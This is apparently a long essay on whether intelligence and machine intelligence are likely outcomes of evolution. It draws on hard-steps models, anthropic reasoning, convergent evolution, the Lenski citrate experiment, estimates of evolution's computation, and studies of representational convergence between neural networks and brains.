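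A graph of EQ over the past 200 million years rises towards humans. Lineweaver answers that a graph of nose length would rise towards elephants. Tracing the most extreme feature of any living species back through its ancestors will show a trend. Most of the other groups on the graph stayed at about the same EQ after splitting from the human line. Lineweaver attributes the exceptions (birds, dolphins, and the group of hoofed animals and carnivores) to shared ancestry. He is right that the human line can't represent all the others, but the exceptions are still some evidence of a trend beyond it. Shared genes may explain how brains could grow, but they don't explain why selection favoured larger ones.

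He also points out that if humanlike intelligence were so useful, animals on separate continents should have evolved it independently, and none did. Isolated lands provide a natural experiment in restarting history. South America produced a sabre-toothed predator much like the sabre-toothed cats, although its closest living relatives are marsupials. New Zealand produced the kea, a parrot that is good at solving puzzles. But no native animal in South America, New Zealand, Australia or Madagascar evolved to make complex technology.

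There are few of these tests, though. Suppose five isolated landmasses count as separate tests, and each had a one-in-five chance of producing a technological species in the time available. All five would fail about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If the chance were one in two, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time. The landmasses are good evidence that a technological species isn't nearly certain to evolve within tens of millions of years, but we can't use them to tell a modest chance from a tiny one. People also reached all these places, which ended the tests. Lineweaver admits a similar difficulty about heads. They evolved only once, but the first animals with heads may have prevented others from evolving them.

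### Whether intelligence pays

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought intelligence would often evolve because "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". The biologist Ernst Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants have done well without it. He counted only one of more than 28 main groups of animals that had evolved intelligence, with cephalopods as a doubtful second. Sagan objected that some early microbes were our ancestors, so microbes had evolved intelligence. But Lineweaver points out that other microbes have remained microbes for the roughly 3 billion years since then.

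Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that nobody has shown that intelligence helps a lineage last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Birds with relatively large brains die less often, but large-brained mammal species face a higher risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, small litters and late weaning. When an asteroid killed most dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, with varied diets, and intelligence isn't among the reasons given in studies of the survivors. Klotz adds that only humans have created threats to their own existence, such as nuclear weapons. He thinks artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can, would bring the same danger even if its goals matched ours.

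Several of Klotz's comparisons are uneven. The 450 million years he gives for horseshoe crabs is the age of the whole group, not of any single species, and mammals as a group have lasted over 200 million years. Klotz himself warns of survivorship bias, since the simple lineages that lasted are easier to see than the many that vanished. We also can't learn from past mass extinctions how a species able to deflect an asteroid would fare, because none existed. He calls this the most compelling objection, and answers that humans have so far created dangers faster than ways to prevent them.

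Intelligence is also probably not the only trait that endangers its owners. Cyanobacteria, one of Klotz's examples of a durable lineage, released oxygen into the air that was poisonous to much of the life around them, and may have set off an ice age that threatened the cyanobacteria too. Machines have no pregnancies or litters, so part of the evidence from mammals doesn't apply to them.

Even if Klotz is right about survival, a trait that shortens a lineage's life can still evolve often. Lizards, for example, have repeatedly given rise to all-female species that reproduce without sex, though these tend not to last. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect few intelligent species at any one time than to expect that they rarely evolve.

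### Why only one population learned to eat citrate

Researchers cannot rerun the evolution of animals, but they have rerun part of Richard Lenski's *E. coli* experiment, in which one of twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate. They did this by thawing bacteria frozen at different points in that population's history. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) used these reruns to test whether the change had needed just one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. If so, bacteria from every generation should have had the same small chance of evolving the ability, but only bacteria from later generations evolved it again.

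Blount found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate-eaters more often, which indicated that earlier mutations had made the ability more likely to evolve.

*E. coli* already has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it is normally inactive when oxygen is present. The citrate-eaters' DNA showed that a copying error had duplicated a stretch of DNA and put the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. The first citrate-eaters were weak, and extra copies of the new arrangement made them stronger. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one of the earlier mutations that helped. Selection had favoured this mutation because it improved growth on acetate, another food, and it happened to keep the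 weak citrate-eaters from dying out.

Conway Morris accepts that the evolution of citrate use in a flask of *E. coli* was a real case of contingency but considers it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability through small rings of DNA called plasmids. He has a good point, because it was close to certain that some microbe would feed on citrate, even though the ability's evolution in a particular flask was a matter of luck.

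As in Avida, the chance of a new ability evolving also depended heavily on how useful its early stages were in the environment. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* describes experiments in which citrate was the bacteria's only source of carbon. Citrate-eaters appeared repeatedly, within 12 to 100 generations, through the same kind of genetic change. Lenski's bacteria also had glucose, so a weak ability to use citrate helped them less.

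Other results from Lenski's flasks were very repeatable. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70 percent fitter than the ancestor, and two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. Yet Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after 30 years citrate-eating had evolved in only one of the twelve populations. Evolution improved the bacteria's existing abilities much more reliably than it produced a new one that depended on several earlier changes.

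### Problem-solving and cumulative technology

Animal intelligence may follow a similar pattern. Flexible problem-solving has evolved in apes, crows, parrots and octopuses, and octopuses at least seem to have evolved it largely independently. This supports the convergence claim reasonably well, but only for lineages that already have nerve cells and an active way of life, and most of those have not evolved general problem-solving.

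Cumulative technological culture is a different achievement, in which people learn techniques from others, improve them and pass them on, until they can make things that nobody could have invented alone. An engineer who designs a computer chip builds on the work of earlier miners, chemists and mathematicians, while a raven that uses a stone to open a box starts more or less where its grandparents did. Klotz calls this capacity arguably the most distinctive feature of human general intelligence. Only one lineage is known to have developed it far enough to build complex machines. Neanderthals also made sophisticated tools, but they were close relatives of modern humans and inherited much of the same capacity, so they don't count as a second origin.

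Some of the ingredients occur elsewhere. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box. Other bees learned the solution from them, but bees without a trained demonstrator never found it. Nobody has seen bees add a third step and then a fourth.

A capable brain may also evolve in an animal with little chance of accumulating technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, as Lineweaver notes, but they have no hands and can't light a fire underwater. Octopuses have dexterous arms, but most live only a year or two, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so they can't teach their young. Humans had hands, language, long childhoods and life on land. If technology needs such a combination, the frequent evolution of clever animals doesn't make it likely, just as the spread of bacteria that thrive on glucose didn't make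 bacteria that could eat citrate likely.

Machine intelligence requires cumulative culture. An ape or crow, however clever, can't build a computer without an inherited stock of techniques. The AI research that Hannun compares to evolution, in which designs pass from paper to paper, is itself an example of cumulative culture, and language models learn from the writing that this culture produced.

Humans are the only species known to have developed a technological civilisation. This doesn't refute the claim that AI is inevitable, which is about what happens once such a civilisation exists. But it weakens any direct inference from the repeated evolution of intelligence in animals to AI as a likely result of life. It is hard to estimate how likely intelligent animals were to develop a technological civilisation, because only a species that had already done so could ask the question.

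## What our own existence can show about the difficulty of intelligence

Several writers have nevertheless argued directly from human evolution to AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared brains with wings. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought evolved minds should give engineers the same confidence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into steps:

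1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, producing it was not very hard for evolution.
3. If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument is appealing because natural selection is blind, whereas engineers can plan, use theories and copy what works. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that people have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never did. But evolution had far more time and trials, so step 3 needs separate evidence about what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom examine step 2 most closely, although it looks safer because evolution evidently succeeded.

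### A success that every observer would find

Suppose life exists on ten trillion planets. On the easy hypothesis, human-level intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 of them, which makes a trillion planets with intelligent inhabitants. On the hard hypothesis, it evolves on 1 in a trillion, which makes ten. Even if the hard hypothesis is true, the inhabitants of those ten planets will all find that evolution produced intelligent life on their planet, just as we do. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places with observers can be observed from within.

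This observation selection effect does not apply to everything that evolved. Bats have sonar, but observers could have evolved on a planet where nothing did. If sonar evolves on only 1 percent of planets with observers, we would probably not have found it on ours, and if it evolves on all of them, we were certain to find it. Finding it therefore favours the second possibility by 100 to 1. We can't reason about our own intelligence this way, because we would have found it on our planet however rarely it evolves.

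Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and most of the debate is about two rules. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose we start out thinking the easy and hard hypotheses are equally likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should still think so after learning that we evolved, because every evolved intelligent being learns this whichever hypothesis is true. Under the self-indication assumption, we should weight each hypothesis by the number of observers that would exist if it were true. If populations are similar from planet to planet, there would be a hundred billion times as many observers under the easy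 hypothesis, so it becomes a hundred billion times as likely as the hard one.

The second answer would help defenders of the evolutionary argument, but it is suspiciously strong. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard hypothesis by a million to one, the easy hypothesis would still be favoured by 100,000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone who uses the rule and gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in such a universe.

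The self-sampling assumption has odd consequences too. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If you wake up in room 7, then under this assumption the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of heads. The answer depends on the reference class. If it contains only people in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even.

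*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) defends a third rule, which multiplies the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person at random from all observers. Doubling the number of observers doubles the first probability and halves the second, so the rule doesn't favor hypotheses with more observers, and the easy and hard hypotheses remain equally probable.

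This changes if the universe might have had no observers. With only a billion life-bearing planets, intelligence has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of evolving anywhere under the hard hypothesis, but is practically certain to evolve under the easy one. Our existence then favours the easy hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1, by the method of Brewer and colleagues. So the selection effect can hide extreme difficulty only if there are enough planets for intelligence to evolve somewhere despite very low odds on each.

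Without the self-indication assumption, the mere fact that we evolved gives little support to step 2 in a large universe. Better evidence has to come from details of Earth's history that observers would not necessarily find.

### Carter's hard steps

One such detail is how long intelligence took to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the Earth's age, about 4.5 billion years, with the Sun's expected lifetime, about 10 billion. He found it strange that the two figures were so close, because he saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star.

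Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, compared with how long a planet stays habitable. If it takes much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If the two times are about the same, that would be a coincidence. If it takes much longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them while they are still habitable. Carter preferred this last explanation.

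Brandon Carter proposed that our evolution included at least one hard step, a necessary event expected to take far longer to occur than a planet stays habitable. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time".

The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences with locks. In his example, someone has to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds within an hour. In successful attempts, the three hardest locks take about the same time, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Replacing the hardest lock with one that would take a million years makes success much rarer but barely changes the times in successful attempts.

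The same reasoning gives a formula. Let T be the length of the habitable window, and suppose that all n hard steps occurred within it. Each step had the same tiny chance of happening in any year once its predecessors were complete, so the dates behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T and then put in order. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, all with the same average length:

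average gap = T/(n + 1)

The last gap runs from the final step to the end of the window. If our own evolution was the final step, the time Earth has left is therefore an estimate of T/(n + 1), and we can solve for n. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) reports that later climate models cut the habitable window from 10 billion years to between 5 and 6 billion, because the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before it burns out. With 4.5 billion years already gone, the estimates are:

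| Habitable window (billion years) | Time left (billion years) | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 5.3 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

These estimates are rough, because a single history can differ a lot from the average. The chance that all n steps finish within the first fraction f of the window is fⁿ. If Earth has 1.1 billion years left, f is about 0.8. The chance of finishing this early is then about 21 percent with seven hard steps, 1 percent with twenty and one in three billion with a hundred. Our date of arrival is therefore compatible with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds.

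But the formula gives the number of hard steps only if we assume there were some. It can't show whether each step would typically take a thousand or a trillion times as long as the window.

### How rare the steps might be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the difficulty of up to four steps: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each step, they first gave equal probability to every tenfold range of expected waiting time, from about five minutes (faster than bacteria divide) to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the steps, taking into account that nobody would be here to date them if any had failed to occur.

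Their version with three transitions left out sex and dated life to 3.8 billion years ago and complex cells to 1.8 billion. Before using these dates, they gave a 27 percent probability that an Earth-like planet has at least a 1 percent chance of completing the transitions in time. Using the dates lowered that probability to 0.2 percent and raised the probability that this chance is below one in a trillion from 49 to 94 percent.

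The dates can rule out fast transitions but not slow ones. A transition that took a billion years is unlikely to have an expected time of a hundred million years. But an expected time of a trillion years fits the dates about as well as one of a billion billion, because in either case observers would exist only where the transition happened to come early.

The extreme figures therefore come largely from the longest waiting time that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed. They calculated that, in the version with three transitions, lowering this limit to about 6 billion years would give even odds that an Earth-like planet has more than a 10 percent chance of success. They consider such a low limit unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life or complex cells. That ignorance is a fair reason not to assume that the transitions were easy, but it is poor evidence that one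 of them takes 10¹⁹ years. The timing is much better evidence that intelligence isn't very easy to evolve than it is for any particular estimate of its rarity.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also accept that the self-indication assumption would reverse their conclusion. They reject it for now because of its strange consequences.

### Whether the Earth itself set the pace

Carter assumed that nothing in the environment had greatly delayed our arrival. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, that humans evolved late because the Earth could not have supported us for most of its history. The air had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of that history. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, judging by the highest human settlements, and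 open fires need about 88 percent. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived here for just the last 9 percent of Earth's history.

Advocates of hard steps usually look for events that happened only once. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans, and they are also fairly evenly spaced, with gaps averaging 0.84 billion years. Mills and colleagues offer three other reasons why an event might appear unique:

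- Other lineages made the same transition but died out without leaving a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella*, for example, acquired its own photosynthetic organelles around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. It has three known species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If *Paulinella* had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.
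- The first lineage to make the transition may have taken the available resources and left no room for a second.
- The transition may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began without oxygen, and some of its descendants then filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues offer a model with no hard steps as an alternative to Carter's, but they do not claim to have falsified his. Their model requires the environmental changes to have been likely, including the rise of oxygen, which came from photosynthesis. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a fluke, the late supply of oxygen explains why humans could not have evolved earlier but doesn't make them any more probable. Mills and colleagues argue that once this kind of photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They also acknowledge that other planets might oxygenate more slowly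 or never.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen argument. They set the chance of the last two transitions to zero until oxygen levels were high enough, which made fast transitions more plausible. But they still found a more than 60 percent probability that transition rates were so low that intelligent life had less than a one in a trillion chance of arising. This result also depends on their range of waiting times.

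Watson responds by combining the two models. He accepts that some steps led to long environmental changes and that the next step could not happen until these were complete. If the delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last step becomes:

expected date = (nT + Δ)/(n + 1)

Suppose T is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared after 4.56 billion. Without environmental delays, the best fit is n = 4 hard steps. With delays totaling 1.5 billion years, it falls to about 2.7. Watson favors a history with two hard steps in the distant past, oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the complex cell, followed by the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. Longer environmental delays reduce the number of hard steps needed to fit the dates, but even one hard step could make intelligence extremely rare.

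Telescopes could help settle the dispute, because we can observe other planets whether or not complex life has evolved on them. Watson predicts that oxygen-rich atmospheres like the modern Earth's will be so rare that astronomers almost certainly won't find one. Mills and colleagues predict that such atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for it together with gases such as methane, which would not last long alongside oxygen without a constant supply.

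Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also make a prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that can burn for a trillion years. If planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as ours, hard steps would have much more time to occur there, and most observers like us would live there. Because we orbit a different kind of star, they conclude that something makes those planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) also argues that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us, but it reasons from the same fact, so it isn't an independent test. Studies of climate and radiation on those planets would provide one.

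### What convergence adds

The selection effect applies only partly to convergent evolution. Any observers will find that intelligence evolved once, in their own ancestors, but their existence doesn't guarantee that they will also find clever octopuses and crows. If the step from a simple nervous system to an octopus's abilities had required a one-in-a-trillion accident, we should not expect to see it repeated on the same planet. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that repeated cases are strong evidence that getting from the first nervous systems to animals like these was not extremely difficult.

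Animals that evolved large brains separately may still have shared good luck before their lineages diverged. If the nerve cells they inherited from their common ancestor were a fluke, all of them benefited from it. The same is true of any inconspicuous feature of that ancestor that later made larger brains possible. Lineages can also share good luck in their surroundings. If birds and mammals could evolve large brains only because an asteroid had removed most of the dinosaurs, ravens and apes are not independent evidence that such brains evolve easily.

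Convergence also gives no direct evidence about the step from a crow's or an ape's abilities to a human's, because only the human lineage is known to have taken it. The step could still have been easy, since the first technological species may prevent a second by driving rivals extinct or occupying the role they would have filled. In that case, observers would usually find themselves alone however easy the step was. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an octopus's or crow's brain may work in a way that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a good starting point for general intelligence.

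Under the hard-step model, there was probably at most one hard step in the past 6 million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Suppose there were four hard steps and the emergence of humans was the last. The other three could have fallen anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that one of them fell within those 6 million is only about 0.4 percent. But a single hard step in that period would be enough to make human-level intelligence very rare, even on planets with many clever animals.

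### Evolution's computation as a yardstick

A second version of the evolutionary argument holds that if evolution found human intelligence by trial and error, a computer could in principle repeat the search, so engineers would not need to be clever. The question is how much computation this would take.

Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate by counting neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive today, and giving each one a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons makes 10²⁴. They multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations in a very simple model and as many as 10¹⁰ in a detailed one, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need only one per neuron. They then asked what speed of computer could simulate a billion years of this in a single year, and arrived at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second.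 Over the year, this comes to between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. (Multiplying out the inputs they list gives a higher minimum, of about 3 × 10⁴¹.)

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on AI forecasting. Her central estimate was that our ancestors' nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations.

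Engineers might need far less computation. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the figure by 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, but that they have no good way to choose between these.

However, none of these estimates includes the computation needed to simulate bodies or surroundings, and all of them count only one planet. If intelligence evolves on 1 planet in a trillion, repeating evolution reliably would take about a trillion Earths, which raises Cotra's figure to 10⁵³. The selection effect therefore weakens this version of the argument too, because evolution's computation on Earth is a safe upper limit only if Earth was not unusually lucky.

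Developers rarely publish how much computation they use to train their best models. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at a few times 10²⁶ operations, so 10²⁸ is a generous allowance for 2026. Cotra's figure is still ten trillion times larger. Language models trained with so much less computation can write software and prove new theorems, so engineers evidently don't have to repeat evolution to get much of what it produced. This is much better evidence for step 3 than anything in the fossil record.

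Models that learned from human writing are weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to find from scratch, because their training computation doesn't include the computation that went into producing that writing. Counting only the training run is like counting only a child's few years of learning when estimating how much computation human intelligence required.

This matters less for the inevitability claim. Any civilisation that can build computers has brains to study and almost certainly has many records to learn from. Training has succeeded with far less computation than evolution used, which suggests that such a civilisation would not need as much as evolution did to build machine intelligence, whether or not it was very lucky to exist.

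### The absence of visible aliens

If technological civilisations are common and inevitably build machine intelligence, we might expect to see signs of their machines. In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could spread across the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed. Tipler thought it would use probes that copy themselves, like von Neumann's machine. Since no such probes seem to have arrived, they concluded that no other technological civilisation has arisen in our galaxy.

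Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends this argument to the rest of the universe. He models something that spreads and transforms everything it reaches. The results depend on how often a galaxy launches it, how fast it travels, and when the launches could first have begun. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and launches began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by now. Ten times as many launches would leave only about 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1 percent, of the universe untouched. If it spreads at near the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies is enough to fill half the universe.

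These strict limits apply directly only to machines that spread relentlessly, not to machine intelligence in general. For us to see spreading machines, planets must produce technological civilisations, the civilisations must build machine intelligence, the machines must travel between the stars, and we must be able to detect them. The inevitability claim covers only the second condition, so it could be true in a universe that looks empty if technological civilisations are extremely rare or if their machines stay at home. Mills and colleagues add that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

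The lack of any sign of alien technology would count against the claim that machine intelligence is inevitable if we knew that technological civilisations were common and that their machines would spread visibly, but we know neither. Supposing that AI usually destroys its makers doesn't do much to explain the lack of signs, because the machines that did so could still spread.

The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which intelligence evolves easily. This makes the absence of any sign of alien civilisations more worrying, because it suggests that the obstacle comes after intelligence evolves. Perhaps civilisations destroy themselves, or travel between the stars is impractical. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by Katja Grace that this should lower our confidence in AI capable of interstellar travel, since such an AI would be good at overcoming the practical barriers.

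Our failure to see such machines is also subject to a selection effect. In Kipping's model, a region that the machines have transformed no longer produces observers like us. Such observers must therefore live where the machines haven't yet arrived. If the machines travel at almost the speed of light, their light would reach those observers only shortly before the machines did.

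## Whether neural networks and brains arrive at the same representations

Life on Earth has only one history to study, but researchers can train neural networks repeatedly and record all their internal activity. This lets them test whether separate searches produce systems that work alike internally, a question the world-model theorem left open.

### How to compare two representations

A representation is the internal pattern by which a brain or network encodes an input. In a network, it is a list of numbers giving the activity of each unit in a layer. Researchers compare representations by checking whether two systems treat the same inputs as similar. Comparing two networks' lists number by number would be pointless, because the fifth unit in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth unit in the other.

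Suppose a vision model turns six photographs into lists of numbers, and a language model does the same with their captions. For each photograph, we find the two other photographs with the most similar lists, and then we do the same for each caption.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
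| Dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 1 |
| Horse | dog, cat | dog, cart | 0.5 |
| Cart | car, lorry | horse, lorry | 0.5 |
| Car | lorry, cart | lorry, cart | 1 |
| Lorry | car, cart | car, cart | 1 |

The average overlap is 5/6, or about 0.83. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average by chance, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. That is 0.4 here and about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so a score means little unless we know k and n.

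Neighbour overlap ignores the distances between items. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarity of every pair of items in one model with the similarity of the same pair in the other, much like a correlation. If every town had the same nearest towns on two maps, but one map stretched some distances more than others, the maps would have perfect neighbour overlap but a lower CKA.

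### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either will recover the same structure behind them.

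Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training data and objectives. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours (the items it represented as most similar) matched those in the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16, far above the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

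Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models are also more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks tend towards simple solutions, and the researchers think this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

They also have a mathematical argument for contrastive learning, a kind of training in which a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Under ideal conditions, the similarity it learns for two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

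PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each has a probability of 1 in 100, they would occur together 1 time in 10,000 by chance. If they actually do so 1 time in 1,000, their PMI is log 10. Suppose every event in the world has exactly one picture and one sentence of its own. Pictures would then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences, so a model trained on either would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found that co-occurrence in photographs and in text gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which resembled the one people perceive.

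Most of what people write does not fit this assumption. The sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to convey in a photograph, and no caption includes everything visible in a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that such missing information limits how similar the models' representations can become.

### Corrections for chance and scale

The scores could also rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider layers raise CKA even between unrelated models, unless the number of test items rises too. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with 30 and 40 layers produce 1,200 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

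To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually gave. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

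*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. More capable models shared more links, but this trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88 percent of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the earlier measure.

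Shi and colleagues also question Gröger's result for CKA. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from features of each model on its own. When they compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best match, the trend had the same direction after the correction as before. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge on distances across the whole collection.

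The small number of test items is a more serious problem. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be other vehicles only because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection to 15 million. A vision model could then match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matched it to a caption about the same make. Among each item's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still more than 10,000 times the chance level, but over 99 percent of the neighbours differed between the two models. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

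Ten neighbours among 15 million is a much stricter test than ten among 1,024, and Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. This is compatible with the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues, who found that the overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 percent of the collection. Vision and language models seem to agree about broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the members of each category differently. Richer captions reduced the difference, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Across 55 language models, the upward trend partly continued among newer models on tests of text prediction and common sense, but not on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

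Captions can also distort the comparison between models. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats each caption as a noisy observation of a scene and separates the noise from the agreement underneath:

measured CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of the images × reliability of the text

If the corrected value is 0.5, the images are perfectly reliable and the text has a reliability of 0.6, the measured value will be 0.3. Kutlu estimated these reliabilities from several captions of the same scene. With single captions, a small model with 22 million parameters agreed better with vision than any of the models with 7 billion did. After the correction, it agreed less well than a family of larger models on video clips. Its uncorrected score was higher partly because its representation changed less when people described the same scene in different words.

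Even a perfect similarity score would not establish what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If the same pattern occurs in response to dogs and to foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes occur by mistake, or it might represent anything that looks like either. Finding the pattern in two models would not settle which. Studying how a model uses the pattern in a task would be more informative than measuring similarity alone.

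### From edges to grid cells

Some of the best evidence of convergence between networks and brains comes from the first stages of vision. Neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to edges at particular angles, and the early layers of image-recognition networks develop similar detectors. Engineers modelled many of these networks partly on the visual cortex, which could explain the likeness, but the detectors probably reflect something about natural images. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained edge detectors from a much simpler program that only had to describe patches of natural photographs with few active units.

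In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to make the more general prediction that whatever pushes models towards a shared representation should also make them more like brains, if brains share that representation.

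Grid cells seemed to provide a much more specific case. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain involved in navigation. Each fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Animals use grid cells for path integration, which means tracking their position by adding up their own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

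In 2018 two teams reported grid-like units in networks they had trained to track position. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported them in other kinds of network too, given "a proper setting of training parameters". Evolution and gradient descent seemed to have independently produced the same peculiar code.

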